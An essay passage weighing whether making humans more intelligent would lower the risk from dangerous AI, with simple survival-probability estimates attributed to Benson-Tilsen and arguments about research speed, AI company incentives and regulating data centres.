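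He also uses a "reversal test" to argue that making people more intelligent would probably help, because making them less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI and today's level is unlikely to be the best possible one. The first premise is the weak point, because people who couldn't design advanced computer chips couldn't build a superintelligence. A less intelligent humanity might well be safer from this danger, though worse off in most other ways.

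Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* estimates how much a late solution would help. Suppose a dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, if one hasn't already. The chance of getting through 40 years without one is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, and the chance for 50 years is 7.7%. A solution in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore raise the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10%, the gain would be about 1 point.

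The survey gives a similar result. Its median answers imply about a 20% chance that the AI it describes will first arrive between 2065 and 2100, or nearly 6 percentage points per decade. But both calculations assume that the AI would be fatal and that the smarter people would find a solution. If they had only a 50% chance of finding one, the benefit would be half as large.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. A member of the reading group in *SRG 4* raised this objection in 2014, and Benson-Tilsen develops it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Intelligence speeds up work that depends on difficult ideas, such as speculative AI research. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, so it would speed up less. AI companies could also offer the new geniuses high pay and status, and might hurry to finish before those geniuses found a way to stop them.

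Making everyone smarter might not be enough to solve alignment in time. Suppose a dangerous AI is 40 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If smarter researchers double the speed of both projects, the AI arrives in 20 years and the solution in 30. The AI still arrives first, and the disaster comes 20 years earlier. For the solution to arrive first, alignment research would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as AI research.

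Benson-Tilsen gives some reasons to think it might. Smarter researchers may see the danger sooner and refuse to work on AI. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify building a risky machine to do the same thing. But he admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, and that years of warnings haven't stopped talented people from joining AI companies.

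A halt would improve the chances of solving alignment, because governments can find and regulate the large data centres used to train the biggest models. It would be much harder to stop someone from working out a better design on an ordinary computer, and smarter people would speed up that kind of work most.
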